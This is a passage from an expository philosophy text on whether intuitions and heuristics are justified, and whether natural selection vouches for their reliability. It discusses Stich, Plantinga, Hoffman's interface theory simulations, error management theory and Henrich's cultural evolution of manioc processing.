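Fielders, like chess masters, did well before anyone explained how, so if they were justified in relying on their methods, their justification didn't come from the explanation. A hospital that had tested the doctor's one-sign method on hundreds of patients would likewise have good reason to use it, even if nobody could say why it worked. So a belief can be justified without an explanation of why the method behind it works.

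Explaining why a rule works doesn't justify everyone whose answers match the rule's. If someone guesses that Hamburg is larger than Cologne, his guess isn't justified just because a good rule would have given the same answer. The proofs about take-the-best apply to people who use that rule, and psychologists disagree about how many do. In one pair of experiments by Newell and colleagues, participants followed each of its steps 75 to 92 per cent of the time, but only a third of them followed all the steps nearly all the time.

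A person can reason about a rule they follow without knowing why it works. They can notice when it gives a bad result, compare it with another rule and decide to stop using it. Chater and colleagues therefore overstate what is at stake when they warn that without rational norms, thought would be just "a collection of uninterpreted procedures".

An explanation of why a heuristic works does provide a reason to expect its success to continue or to stop. Suppose nurses on a ward decide which of two babies to check first by looking for a falling temperature, and consider other signs only if temperature doesn't settle the choice. They have been right nine times in ten. The hospital then buys incubators that automatically keep each baby's temperature steady. A nurse who knows only the rule's record has no particular reason to change her method, and will learn of the problem from her mistakes. If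 the rule is now right six times in ten, she will make about eight mistakes in the next twenty decisions, where she used to make two. A nurse who knows that the rule worked because sick babies lose heat can see, before she makes any of those mistakes, that the incubators will hide the sign.

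## Does evolution vouch for our intuitions?

People seem to inherit some of their ways of judging. A nurse has to learn which signs go with infection, but nobody teaches a baby to see depth or to startle at a loud noise. A popular argument is that we have reason to trust these inherited ways of judging, because ancestors who judged badly would have left few descendants. In 1969 the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine wrote that creatures whose predictions are always wrong have "a pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind".

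### The argument from selection

In full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Animals that form false beliefs about their surroundings tend to die before they can breed.
2. Everyone alive descends from animals that did breed.
3. People inherit many of their ways of judging from those ancestors.
4. So people's natural ways of judging are mostly reliable.

Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, finds a version of this argument in the work of Daniel Dennett, with the added premise that a way of reasoning is rational if it usually produces true beliefs. If that is right, psychologists who report that people often reason badly must be misinterpreting their results. Stich sides with the psychologists. In one experiment he cites, 128 university students saw four half-covered cards and had to say which halves they needed to uncover to find out whether every card with a circle on the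 left also had one on the right. Only five chose correctly. But in another experiment, 22 of 24 people solved a similar problem about sealed envelopes and postage stamps. The argument from selection can allow for this difference, because it doesn't require natural ways of judging to work equally well on unfamiliar problems.

Quine claims only that people's inborn sense of which things are alike is presumably a product of natural selection, insofar as it gives them reasonable success in simple predictions (quoted in Evolving Thoughts, *Evolution Quotes*, 2012). He adds that scientists eventually replace it with better standards of similarity.

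The argument also has little direct bearing on Darlene's case, because none of her ancestors survived by recognising sepsis in premature babies. Natural selection may have made her good at learning patterns, but whether she learned the right ones depended on the cues and feedback on her ward.

### Evidence, or the justification itself?

Someone who knows some biology might use the evolutionary argument as evidence that an inherited intuition is reliable, which would meet the public demand that somebody have a reason to trust it. But people were justified in trusting their eyes before Darwin, so the argument can't be the only thing that justifies trust in eyesight.

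Some philosophers make the bolder claim that the history itself justifies the belief, whether or not anybody knows about it. They need an account of what a faculty is for, and Ruth Millikan provided one in 1984. On her account, the function of a trait is whatever it did in the past that explains why it is still around. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping. A trait can also have a function it rarely performs. The function of a sperm is to fertilise an egg, though very few ever do.

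Peter Graham has applied this idea to justification. On his view, a faculty justifies beliefs if its function is to produce true beliefs reliably and it is working as it did when it acquired that function. Alvin Plantinga's 1993 theory is about what turns a true belief into knowledge. Plantinga requires that the person's faculties be working properly in the sort of environment they were designed for, that the relevant part of the design aim at truth, and that the design be a good one.

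Graham's view is attractive when applied to Renée, the victim of the evil demon. It implies that if her eyesight evolved in the ordinary way and nothing is wrong with it, she is justified in believing what she seems to see, even though the demon makes all those beliefs false. On Plantinga's view, she lacks knowledge because she is in the wrong environment.

### A Darlene without a past

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, producing an exact copy of him. Suppose the lightning copies Darlene instead. On her first night of existence, the copy walks into the ward, glances at a baby and thinks that it looks ill. She will be right as often as Darlene. But she has no ancestors and has never learnt anything, so on a strictly historical view her eyes and brain have no functions and her belief is unjustified. It seems strange to trust one woman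 and not the other when they differ only in their past. The case of Noramoon, who became clairvoyant by accident, raises the same doubt about Lyons's theory.

Millikan answers that the copy has no beliefs at all, because what a thought is about also depends on its history. That removes the counterexample, but most people will find it harder to accept than the original problem. A defender could instead say that functions can come from learning. The copy's faculties would acquire functions as she goes on relying on her judgements because they succeed, so she would be justified after some weeks on the ward but not on the first night. This resembles the case of Anna, the nurse who grew up on a sheep farm, but Anna became justified by gaining evidence, whereas the copy already seems to remember six years of cases on her first night.

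The example is far-fetched, and people's reactions to it may be weak evidence. Still, it suggests that a good history matters mainly because it usually produces a reliable faculty. Even those who disagree must assume that selection favoured getting things right, and Stich argues that it often doesn't.

### Garcia's rats

In experiments by John Garcia and others, rats ate or drank something with a distinctive taste and then received enough radiation to make them ill. After this happened once, they avoided the taste. Other laboratories found the same effect when the radiation came as much as twelve hours after the meal. The rats did not learn to avoid the cage where they had eaten, or food pellets of a particular size. If they had eaten two things, they were more likely to avoid the less familiar one than the one they had eaten last.

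In the laboratory, a rat that falls ill and infers that a new food poisoned it is wrong. Stich suspects that this inference is usually wrong in the wild too, since infections unrelated to food probably cause most of a rat's illnesses, though he admits that he knows of no figures. He argues that no biologist would be puzzled if he were right, because a rat that wrongly avoids ten harmless foods loses a few meals, whereas a rat that goes back to a poisonous one may die.

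In *Rationality, Reliability, and Natural Selection*, Feldman replies that some of Stich's criticisms rest on unsubstantiated interpretations of psychological experiments. The rats may avoid the food without having any beliefs about it, just as a person who has had food poisoning can feel sick at the smell of prawns while knowing that they are fresh. Stich answers that the distinction between aversion and belief doesn't matter much, because selection could favour beliefs that are usually false for the same reason that it favours aversions to harmless food.

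### The cost of missing a snake

The same reasoning works with numbers. An animal hears a rustle in the grass and can either jump back or carry on. Suppose that jumping when there is no snake costs 1 unit, in energy and lost feeding time, and that carrying on when there is a snake costs 100. If the chance of a snake is *p*, carrying on costs 100*p* on average and jumping costs 1 − *p*. Jumping is therefore cheaper whenever:

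100*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/101

At that threshold, about 100 of every 101 jumps are false alarms. The animal also jumps at rustles that are more likely to be snakes, so overall it will be right more often than once in 101 jumps, but most of its jumps may still be false alarms.

Suppose that snakes cause 20 of every 1,000 rustles. The table compares an animal that never jumps, one that always jumps, and one that looks first and loses half a unit each time it looks. Over 1,000 rustles, the animal that looks misses 1 of the 20 snakes and jumps at 98 of the 980 harmless rustles.

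| Policy | Snakes missed | False alarms | Total cost | Judgements that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never jump | 20 | 0 | 2,000 | 98% |
| Always jump | 0 | 980 | 980 | 2% |
| Look first | 1 | 98 | 698 | 90% |

If we treat each jump as a judgement that there is a snake, the animal that is right most often loses the most. Looking first is the best policy here, but if each look used up a whole unit, its total loss would rise to 1,198, and jumping at everything would be better.

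The psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss turned this idea into error management theory in 2000. They proposed that when one kind of mistake was regularly more harmful to reproductive success than the other during human evolution, selection produced a bias towards the less harmful mistake. Their best-known example is that men tend to overestimate women's sexual interest in them. They suggest that a missed chance to have children reduced a male ancestor's reproductive success more than a rejection did.

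But a bias in behaviour doesn't have to involve a false belief. An animal could judge correctly that there is a 2 per cent chance of a snake and jump anyway, just as Darlene could be justified in waking the physician over a one-in-five chance of infection. So evolution has made people's intuitions unreliable, rather than just making people cautious, if they think "snake!" at every rustle, but not if they think "that might be a snake". The philosopher Christopher Stephens has also argued that such better-safe-than-sorry cases have limited scope.

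### Is truth a rival to fitness?

Wilkins and Griffiths, in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in three domains*, think it is a mistake to ask whether selection favours truth or fitness. Some frogs signal to each other by waving a back leg. We can sensibly ask whether this evolved because predators can't hear it or because other frogs can see it beside a noisy stream. But it makes no sense to ask whether it evolved because of the noise or because it increased fitness, since being visible in noisy places is how it increased fitness. Likewise, they argue, getting things right is one of the ways animals survive and breed.

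Their main evidence is that the human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's oxygen but makes up only about 2 per cent of its mass. An organ that uses so much energy must do something useful, and it is hard to see what its basic use could be other than finding out about the world. They explain the brain's mistakes by two constraints. Accuracy takes resources that an animal could use to breed or repair its tissues, and an animal that has to act on incomplete information can't reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. On their definition, an animal tracks truth as well as possible if it gets as many relevant truths as its resources allow and accepts no more error than it has to.

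This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that truth makes no difference to selection. Jumping at rustles helps an animal survive only because snakes do make the grass rustle. But under the definition, an animal can track truth as well as possible even if 98 per cent of its alarms are false. A reliabilist judges beliefs by how many of them are true, so would not count those alarms as justified beliefs that there is a snake.

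Wilkins and Griffiths also cite a review by Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett of cases where selection may have favoured false beliefs directly. The most plausible case was people's tendency to overrate themselves and their prospects. If that is right, evolution gives people especially little reason to trust the feeling that their own hunches are unusually good.

### Contests between simulated animals

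The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman goes much further than Stich. He argues that people don't see the world even roughly as it is. He compares perception to a computer screen, where a blue rectangle helps someone find a file, although the file itself isn't blue or rectangular.

*Natural selection and veridical perceptions* (Mark, Marion and Hoffman, 2010) supports the theory with simulations. In these, two animals choose in turn among three territories, each containing between 1 and 100 units of food. One animal sees the exact amounts, while the other sees only green for amounts above some boundary and red for the rest. Seeing more takes time and energy, so the animal with crude vision chooses first and uses less energy to get its information.

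By their formula, the best boundary is 100 ÷ √3, or about 58. An animal that uses it gets about 70 units of food on average when it chooses first. It would get about 75 with perfect vision and about 50 by choosing at random. Crude vision therefore provides most of the benefit, and even a modest penalty for gathering more information can drive the accurate animal to extinction. Although the crude animal sees little detail, it is correct that green means more food than red, so this result is less radical than it sounds.

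For a harder test, they made middling amounts of food the most valuable, as when a shark does better with a small tuna than with a whale. They added an "interface" animal that saw one colour for the best amounts, a second for fairly good ones and a third for poor ones, so it could not tell far too little food from far too much. Its colours showed how good a territory was but not how much food it contained. A third animal also saw three colours, but they had to follow the order of quantity.

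When gathering information used up none of an animal's earnings, the animal with perfect vision did best, earning 65.7 units against the ordered animal, compared with 63.2 for the interface animal. Once perfect vision used up more than about 4.3 per cent of what it earned, the interface animal drove both of the others to extinction. With 30 kinds of resource in each territory, this happened when perfect vision used up only half a per cent.

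Mark and colleagues concluded only that selection can drive accurate perception to extinction. Hoffman later made stronger claims. The abstract of *The Interface Theory of Perception* states that accurate perceptions are never fitter than equally complex ones tuned to fitness. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021) adds a mathematical proof that an animal maximising its expected payoff will outdo one that first estimates the true state of the world.

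A small example shows how the proof works. A red berry is 60 per cent likely to be ripe, which is worth 5 units, and 40 per cent likely to be poisonous, which is worth −20. A blue berry is certainly worth 1. The "truth" animal settles on the most likely state of the red berry, ripe, and eats it. The "fitness" animal works out that the red berry is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 20, or −5, and eats the blue one. But the fitness animal needed accurate probabilities to do this. The truth animal loses because it ignores a 40 per cent chance of poison, which anyone who cared about truth would take into account.

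The philosopher Jonathan Cohen objected in Leiter Reports (2019) that both animals in the original simulations represent something accurately. One represents quantities and the other payoffs, and the researchers designed the game so that the two diverge. Hoffman replied in *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (Leiter Reports, 2019) that perceptions don't accurately represent payoffs either and are only good enough to beat competitors. *On the Evolution of Subjective Experience* (2020) calls the basic result circular, because evolution by definition favours whatever improves fitness.

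### One task or many

The simulated animals had only one task. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, asked what would happen with more than one. They imagine a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. If the frog sees very salty and very fresh pools as the same colour, it can still find a place to lay its eggs. But if the best food lives in fresh water, it will often go hungry.

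In their simulations, 1,000 animals saw each of eleven quantities as red or green and chose among them 100 times in each generation. The value of each quantity depended on the current task. An animal always knew which task it faced, but it could not change how it saw the quantities. Perception counted as accurate if a single cutoff separated all the quantities seen as red from all those seen as green.

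| Number of possible tasks | Simulations in which accurate perception became most common |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | More than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

With 2,000 tasks, 82 per cent of the animals ended up dividing the scale as evenly as they could. This accuracy is still very crude, since an animal that can only tell "small" from "large" knows little about its world. The result also depends on perception staying the same when goals change. Berke and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing to visual illusions, which persist even when people know about them, but they acknowledge that it is controversial.

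Dalla Riva's *Between Interface and Truth* proves a more general result. An animal whose perception serves many tasks does best if it can distinguish any two states of the world that differ in value for at least one of those tasks. It can safely confuse states that have the same value for all of them. Suppose fresh, moderate and salty pools are worth 0, 10 and 0 for laying eggs, and 10, 2 and 2 for feeding. A frog that only laid eggs could treat fresh and salty pools alike. If a frog that also feeds could not tell them apart, it would have to value both at 6 for feeding, the average of 10 and 2, and would be wrong by 4 each time. But if the colour of the stones at the bottom never matters to any of the frog's tasks, selection does not favour seeing that colour correctly.

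*Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, by Hoffman's group, also argues that payoffs rarely preserve the structure of the world. If eleven quantities had eleven different payoffs in random order, the payoffs would have about a one in twenty million chance of rising or falling steadily with quantity. But payoffs in nature are seldom random. For example, two pools that are almost equally salty will be almost equally good for eggs.

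Animals also need to know how to improve their situation. Dalla Riva reports Anderson's objection that an animal that sees only payoffs can tell that something is wrong but not which way to go. A frog in a bad pool, for example, has to know whether to look for saltier or fresher water. Angelucci, in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, argues that in a changing environment, even information that seems useless can increase fitness up to a point. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024), which discusses bees and bats, concludes that spatial perception in particular requires accurate models of the surroundings.

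These results support some intuitions better than others. People use their sense of where things are for walking, throwing, hiding and almost everything else they do, so errors in it would soon cause trouble. A sudden fear of snakes serves only to protect people from snakes, and it can do that well even if it is usually a false alarm.

### Plantinga's argument

Plantinga thinks that evolution casts doubt on reason as well as on intuition, unless God guided it. In *Evolution versus Naturalism*, the target is the combination of evolutionary theory with naturalism, the view that there is no God or anything like God. The argument goes roughly like this:

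1. If naturalism and evolutionary theory are both true, it is unlikely that people's faculties are reliable.
2. Anyone who accepts both and sees this has a defeater for the belief that their faculties are reliable.
3. That defeater extends to everything they believe, including naturalism and evolutionary theory.
4. So nobody can rationally accept both.

The case for the opening premise is that natural selection acts on what animals do, and false beliefs can lead to behaviour that helps them survive. Plantinga imagines a prehistoric man called Paul who wants to be eaten by a tiger. Whenever Paul sees one, he runs off to look for another because he thinks this one is unlikely to eat him. He survives as well as anyone who runs away out of fear.

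However, Paul has to be right about a great deal for his mistake to be harmless. He has to see the tiger where it is and know which way leads away from it. He would also need other harmless mistakes about cliffs, fires and deep water. And if he met a tame tiger, or were caged with a hungry one, his odd wish would soon make him behave differently from a frightened man.

Boudry and Vlerick object that the argument leaves out how much evolution depends on what earlier generations were like, relies on an incoherent view of how beliefs get their content, and conflates everyday beliefs with scientific ones. Paul's case illustrates the first objection. Selection changes existing minds a little at a time, and an ancestor with half of Paul's system, who wanted tigers to eat him but judged them correctly, would not have survived long.

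Everyday beliefs and scientific ones need different defences, because understanding quantum mechanics did not help our ancestors survive. Wilkins and Griffiths defend science indirectly. They argue that people use their everyday abilities to read instruments, check calculations and find their own mistakes. If those abilities are fairly reliable, people can use them to test methods that natural selection did not shape.

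If Plantinga's opening premise were true, this defence would be useless, because anyone who offered it would be relying on the faculties in doubt. A believer who argues that God made human faculties reliable relies on them too. Plantinga can answer that believers never had a reason to doubt their faculties. But naturalists have such a reason only if they accept his premise, and the case of Paul gives them little reason to accept it.

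### Toads and shotgun pellets

Even a faculty that was once useful can fail in new surroundings. Stich describes a species of toad that learns, after a single taste, to avoid a nasty kind of millipede. If someone rolls small metal pellets past the same toad, it keeps eating them until it is full of them. This behavior works in the toad's natural environment, where small moving things that don't taste bad are usually food.

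The numbers in the snake example change in the same way in a city park where only one rustle in 10,000 is a snake. Ignoring a rustle there loses a person 0.01 units on average, while jumping loses almost 1. The fear that once saved people's lives now nearly always wastes their effort. People are also likely to lack an inherited fear of new dangers such as fast cars, which appeared much too recently for natural selection to have prepared people for them.

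Stich thinks that many errors of human reasoning have this origin. One of his examples is the habit of expecting causes to resemble their effects. The Azande people of central Africa treated ringworm with fowl droppings, which look like the infection, and epilepsy with the burnt skull of a red bush-monkey, whose jerky movements resemble a seizure. Stich accepts that the habit may have helped hunter-gatherers, but doubts that anyone should use it to find the causes of cancer or nuclear reactor accidents.

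The argument from selection is therefore weakest for the intuitions people most want to check. Investors, voters and intensive care doctors make judgements that our ancestors had no use for.

### A recipe that nobody could explain

Customs can adapt much faster than genes. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that traditions often contain more knowledge than their followers have. His main example is bitter manioc, a root that releases cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash it to separate the fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid to make a drink and let the rest sit for two more days before baking it.

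Boiling cassava root without the other processing steps would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate stomach trouble. But small amounts of cyanide would remain, and these can cause goitre and nerve damage after many years. A cook could not easily connect such an illness with a step left out long before. If she dropped every step without an obvious purpose, she would save hours of work but might slowly poison her family. Henrich argues that people copied successful families without knowing which of their habits mattered, and safer methods gradually spread.

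This gives tradition something like a track record, though nobody recorded the results. A cook who feels that the mash isn't ready, but can't say why, may have better grounds than a visitor who asks her to prove it. But the Azande remedies were traditions too. Ringworm often clears up by itself, so treating it with fowl droppings could easily have seemed to work.

How much a tradition's survival proves depends on how likely it was to survive anyway. Suppose that over ten generations, people keep 90 per cent of practices that prevent a serious illness, 60 per cent of those that do nothing, and 5 per cent of those that do serious harm. If a practice was equally likely to be any of the three kinds at the start, its survival lowers the chance that it is harmful from 33 to 3 per cent, but raises the chance that it does any good only from 33 to 58 per cent. Survival is much better evidence that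 a practice is safe than that it works, and even this assumes that harmful practices die out. People may keep a harmful practice for centuries if the harm is slow or falls on those who have no say.

A comparison between groups is stronger evidence for a practice than its age alone. Portuguese traders took manioc to West Africa in the seventeenth century, but not the Amazonian methods of preparing it. Henrich reports that chronic cyanide poisoning is still a health problem in parts of Africa. This contrast supports the Amazonian methods, though the two regions differ in other ways, including diet.

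Cultural selection also tests what people do more directly than what they believe. If a cook thought the two-day wait pleased a spirit, her family would be just as safe. The recipe's survival is a reason to follow it, but not to believe in the spirit.

### Does the argument rely on reason?

Anyone who uses the argument from selection as evidence is appealing to reason. Its premises are claims in biology, which scientists support with fossils, genetics and statistics. So the argument can't show that people are entitled to trust intuition without reasoning. If someone uses it to defend eyesight or induction, it is also circular in the way Alston described, since biologists had to look at the fossils and generalise from them.

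Quine didn't mind the circularity. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, he denied that philosophers must justify science from outside it, and thought they could use its findings freely. This is reasonable for someone who only wants to understand why induction works. Hoffman has a related difficulty, because the evidence that animals evolved comes from looking at animals, and on his theory what people see is only an interface. He answers that the argument needs only the abstract mathematics of selection, but mathematics alone can't show that selection produced human perception.

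Graham's use of evolution avoids circularity, because on his view people's faculties justify their beliefs whether or not anyone knows about evolution. But a philosopher who wants to know which faculties have the right history, and whether that history favoured true beliefs or mistakes that did little harm, has to investigate and reason.

The evolutionary argument need not be circular when it concerns a narrow intuition. A biologist can study the fear of snakes without relying on that fear, and may conclude that feeling it is a good reason to look down but weak evidence that a snake is there.

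The same sort of inquiry can also count against an intuition. Wilkins and Griffiths think that selection favours true everyday beliefs but see no similar link for moral ones. Darwin suggested that if people had evolved to live like hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Evolution may explain why most people recoil from the surgeon who kills a healthy visitor, since groups whose members killed each other would not have prospered. But that explanation would be just as good if the surgeon were doing nothing wrong, so it doesn't support the intuition. Some philosophers reply that moral truths are not facts out in the world, so a moral sense doesn't have to detect them the way eyesight detects tigers. They would then need some other way to tell correct moral intuitions from mistaken ones.
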